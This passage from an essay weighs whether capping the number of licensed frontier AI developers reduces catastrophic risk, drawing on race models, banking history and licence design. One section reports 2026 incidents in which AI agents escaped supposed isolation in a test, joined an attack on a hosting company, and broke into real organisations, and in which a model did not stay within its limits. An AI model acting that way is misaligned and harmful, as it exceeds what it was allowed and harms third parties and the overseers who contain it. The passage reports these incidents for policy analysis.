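| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| µ = 5, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| µ = 5, e = 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Cutting five teams to two usually lowers the risk, sometimes by a lot. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams. When everyone's capability is public, more teams mean a closer runner-up, and the leader cuts safety to stay ahead.

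Nobody knows the real values of µ and e, so the percentages are not forecasts. The table is more useful for showing that halving enmity can have as much effect as removing three teams.

### What later models add

Later work mostly supports the link between the number of firms and risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and finds that a more fragmented industry puts more into speed. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though they expect to end up worse off, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. Dziuda told UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*) that one answer is to limit the number of competitors and then support them, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress. This is the closest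 thing in recent research to an argument for a closed list.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares reducing the number of developers with imposing a rule that slows them all. Its model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A racing developer keeps the whole benefit of arriving early and may take the market from its rivals, but it ignores the fact that a catastrophe would destroy their businesses too. With three developers, each one accepts a month's delay only if the safety gain is 33 times as large as the three would require if they decided together.

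| Developers and rule | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five, racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two, racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, slowed by a common rule of at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Three, slowed by the common rule that suits them best | 69 months | 6% |

The 75 per cent is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also tries 25 per cent. The comparison between rows matters most here. A common rule does far better than a shorter list only if it is drastic. The rule in the last row leaves just 0.06 per cent of computing power for research into stronger models. A rule that causes a year's delay achieves only slightly more than cutting the number of developers from three to two. But it can apply to newcomers as well as incumbents, so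 it needs no closed list.

A cap also leaves each licensed developer free to go as fast as it likes. If one of the three alone cuts research to 0.06 per cent of its computing power, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent.

The models differ on whether developers should know how far along their rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues found ignorance safest, but Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms can speed up or pause at any time, and disaster becomes possible once the leader gets ahead of a slowly rising safety threshold. Both firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high they can pace themselves without government intervention, because each has its own profits to lose. Hidden progress makes this harder, because a firm can build up a lead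 before its rival notices.

The difference comes mainly from timing. In Armstrong's model, teams choose once and cannot react, so learning that a rival is close only frightens them. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms watch each other and respond, which seems closer to an industry whose leaders release several models a year. But *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion study of firms that stop for good, finds that faster detection can backfire when trust is moderate, because each firm would rather wait to see the other stop first. So a regulator could not be sure that requiring every licensee to publish its test results would make the race safer.

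*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition may lead two companies to rush out an unsafe product, but may also lead each to hold back and let the other find out whether the technology is safe. The second problem appears when the product is more likely to be unsafe and private testing is not very informative.

There is little evidence from human participants. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60 to 90 per cent made no clear difference, although the researchers had predicted in advance that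 it would. In further analysis, players took more risks when they were behind and after their opponent had taken risks. Because every race had two players, the experiment did not test the effect of the number of competitors, but it does suggest that limiting the list to two developers would not remove the pressure on whichever one is behind.

### Does charter value carry over to AI?

In banking, protected profits give owners something to lose, and they seem to have made some banks more careful. This argument is weaker for AI developers. A bank that makes enough bad loans runs out of money and closes even if no official acts, but an AI developer can do great harm to other people and stay profitable. Protected profits would therefore restrain the developer only if someone would revoke its licence for causing harm.

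Suppose a licence is worth $100 billion to a developer's owners. Releasing a model now instead of testing it for three more months would earn them an extra $2 billion but add a 1 per cent chance of an accident that costs the public $1 trillion. If officials would certainly withdraw the licence after an accident, the owners' expected loss is $1 billion, which is less than the extra earnings, so they release the model. The public's expected loss is $10 billion. The owners would wait if the licence were worth more than $200 billion, or more than $400 billion if there were only a 50 per cent chance that officials would withdraw it after an accident.

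A more valuable licence therefore gives a developer more reason to prevent harms, but only harms that can be traced back to that developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many of the potential harms would fall on third parties.

Closing the list would also make officials less likely to withdraw a licence. Taking away one of three licences could disrupt much of the economy, so they might hesitate for the same reason that governments rescue the largest banks.

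Choi and colleagues give an exact condition for a monopolist to release a product at the right time. The harm to others, divided by the harm the company has to pay for, must equal the benefit to consumers divided by the company's profit. If a developer pays for a tenth of the harm it causes, others bear nine times as much as it does, so consumers would have to gain nine times its profit for the timing to be right. A closed licence raises profits at consumers' expense, which gives the developer too strong an incentive to release early. The threat of losing the licence weakens that incentive, because it adds to what the company loses in an accident.

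Protected profits can also make a race worse, depending on who gets them. In Gan's model, each developer keeps some value whether it wins or loses, and the winner also gets a prize. The prize starts as half of the industry's total value, and three racing developers face a 75 per cent risk. If closing the list tripled what every developer keeps regardless, the prize would shrink to a quarter of the total and the risk would fall to about 49 per cent. If closure tripled the prize instead, the risk would rise to about 81 per cent. Closing the list is therefore likely to make developers more careful if those that lose the race can still expect good profits, and less careful if the leader can expect to take most of the market.

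High market values today offer little reassurance on this point, because a company that fears it will fail has little future profit to protect. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that owners and managers of AI start-ups probably feel pressure both to dominate the market and to survive.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

Leading developers had serious accidents in 2026 despite their wealth and strong market positions. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in August on an OpenAI test of hacking skills that had gone wrong in July. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according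 to Anadolu Agency.

The same companies also slowed their own development. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August. In September it stopped more training after another incident. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given in internal tests.

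Charter value would explain this, since a company with $70 billion of revenue has a lot to lose. But there are other possible explanations. The government had forced a competitor's models off the market in June, so OpenAI may have feared the same treatment. An agent that escapes its test environment threatens the company's own systems and customers, which is reason enough to stop and fix it. OpenAI had also begun to release GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it may have lost little by delaying the next version. And its managers may believe what they say about the risks.

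One way to separate these explanations is to check whether developers with less to lose pause less. The little available evidence does not show that they do. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta was still catching up at the time. Smaller developers disclose less, and few have models capable of an attack on this scale.

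None of this tests a closed licence, because new competitors could enter the market throughout. The incidents do show that a short list of rich companies would still need supervision. The pauses show that a developer will sometimes slow down, at least for weeks, while its rivals continue. *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on whether the developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

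### A cap, a compliance cost and a delay

A safety rule that costs every developer $100 million a year takes 20 per cent of the revenue of a company with $500 million in annual sales, but only about 0.15 per cent for one with $65 billion. The rule would not necessarily keep companies out of the frontier, though. For a company that plans to spend $145 billion a year, as Meta did, $100 million is less than a thousandth of the budget.

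The rule would hurt the companies that build capable models cheaply. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a scenario in which training a frontier model costs $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030, while copying the abilities of the previous generation costs about $5 million. In that scenario, an extra $100 million would raise a frontier developer's costs by less than 1 per cent and multiply a copier's costs by 21. A government could avoid this by applying the rule only above a high threshold, as the bills now in Congress do.

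A delay does little to change which developers lead if it applies equally to all of them, but an unequal delay can be very damaging. If a new model is typically the best available for six months, a 60-day review uses up a third of that time. If officials clear companies they know in 12 days, as they did with GPT-5.6, but take 60 days to clear a company they don't know, that company loses 48 more days than its rivals, in the period when it most needs to win customers.

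Unlike either of these, a cap would have forced a company in Meta's position that was not on the list to buy an incumbent, because it could not have got in by spending more or waiting longer. Each licence would therefore have a scarcity value, and the history of taxi medallions suggests that later owners and their lenders would resist reopening the list.

### Where the customers could go

Closing a list of licensed firms protects those firms only while customers have no alternative, as England's banks of issue and New York's cab owners found. AI customers can already switch to open-weight models, including ones they have downloaded, which no regulator can recall.

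Closing the list could undermine its safety purpose. If a short list raises the price of licensed models, some users will move to developers the licensing authority cannot inspect. More users are likely to move if the price difference is larger, although the most demanding customers would probably stay with the strongest models.

Foreign developers are a harder problem because an American list would not bind them. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in its 2025 sample and American ones released 68, so the list would cover the developers of fewer than half of the models. Closing it might also make the remaining rivalry more hostile. In the simplest version of Armstrong's model, risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. When µ is 1, eight teams with an enmity of 0.5 face a 75 per cent risk, and so do four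 teams with an enmity of 1. A list that halves the number of teams but leaves two hostile national camps might therefore not reduce the risk. Gan's model does not include foreign rivals.

### Shared flaws and slower invention

The shared flaws that worried Narayanan and Kapoor could affect much of the economy at once. Choi and colleagues give the example of hospitals or financial firms that all rely on a few AI systems.

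Suppose each model has a 5 per cent chance of a serious hidden flaw in a given year. With three equally popular models whose flaws are independent, there is about a 14 per cent chance that a third or more of all users are affected in the same year. With twenty such models, at least seven would have to be flawed, which has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of happening. The average share of users affected is 5 per cent in both cases. The choice between few and many banks involves the same trade-off between rare large failures and frequent small ones.

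The advantage of having many models depends on how different they are. If all twenty copy the same methods and train on similar data, a flaw in one may well be in all of them, in which case twenty are no safer than three. Choi and colleagues add that similar technology also encourages companies to rush, because if one company's product is safe, its rival's probably is too, so a company loses more by coming second.

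A closed list would probably slow invention, but this is mostly an inference from other industries. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) says that the expected productivity gains depend largely on AI markets staying innovative and open to new entrants. AI also differs from other industries in that a developer with better models can use them to build the next ones, so a leader may draw further ahead with each generation, as Korinek and Vipra have argued. If entry stays open, a newcomer with a cheaper method might still end that lead. The October scores, which put four companies within five points of one another, show no sign yet that any company has pulled away.

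People who fear catastrophe may count slower progress as a benefit, but closing the list would keep out companies with safer ways of building AI as well as those with reckless plans.

### Designing a licence that stays open, or closes safely

Some of the harm from licensing depends on details that a legislature can choose. Almost all the evidence about these details comes from banking and other old trades, because no AI licence has been in force long enough to study.

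Published criteria and a deadline for decisions make it harder for officials to close a list quietly, as they could under the unpublished American framework of August 2026. It is less clear what should happen when officials miss the deadline. If a missed deadline counts as approval, as in the American AI Security Act, an overworked reviewer may let a dangerous model through. If it counts as refusal, officials can keep newcomers out by delaying. A legislature could instead allow one extension and require officials to justify any further delay to a court.

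An expiry date makes it easier to reopen the industry later, but charter-value theory predicts that a developer will take more risks as that date approaches. A rolling term might avoid this. If every year without a serious breach extended a five-year licence by another year, a careful developer would always have about five years of profit at stake. This idea is deduced from the theory, and no evidence from such licences for banks or AI developers supports it yet.

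If a government auctions a fixed number of licences so that the treasury gets the profit from scarcity, the way winners pay affects their incentive to avoid accidents. A developer that expects its licence to earn it an extra $10 billion a year, and pays for it upfront, would lose that income if officials withdrew the licence, whereas one that pays a $10 billion annual fee would have nothing extra to lose. An auction also favours whoever expects the largest profit, which might be the company that plans to move fastest. The state could therefore hold part of the price as a bond, which the developer would forfeit after a serious accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* similarly proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes so that insurers would insist on minimum precautions.

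Limits on mergers matter more when the number of companies is capped, but England's 1844 penalty on bank mergers may have kept weak banks from finding buyers in a panic. A better rule for AI might be to take the licence of a company that merges or fails and offer it to a newcomer. This would limit concentration, but it conflicts with the aim of stability. Armstrong and colleagues wanted teams to merge because that leaves fewer of them in the race.

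A government that accepts the race models could also regulate the speed of development directly, without capping the number of developers. Everyone who met the conditions would get a licence, and every licence would carry the same limit on research into stronger models. The government would have to reconcile this rule with competition law, under which agreements between rivals to hold back are suspect. Gan suggests distinguishing agreements about the pace of research and safety standards from agreements about prices or output. The government would also need inspectors who can see how developers use their computing power, because a company that secretly broke the limit would still improve its chances of winning the race.
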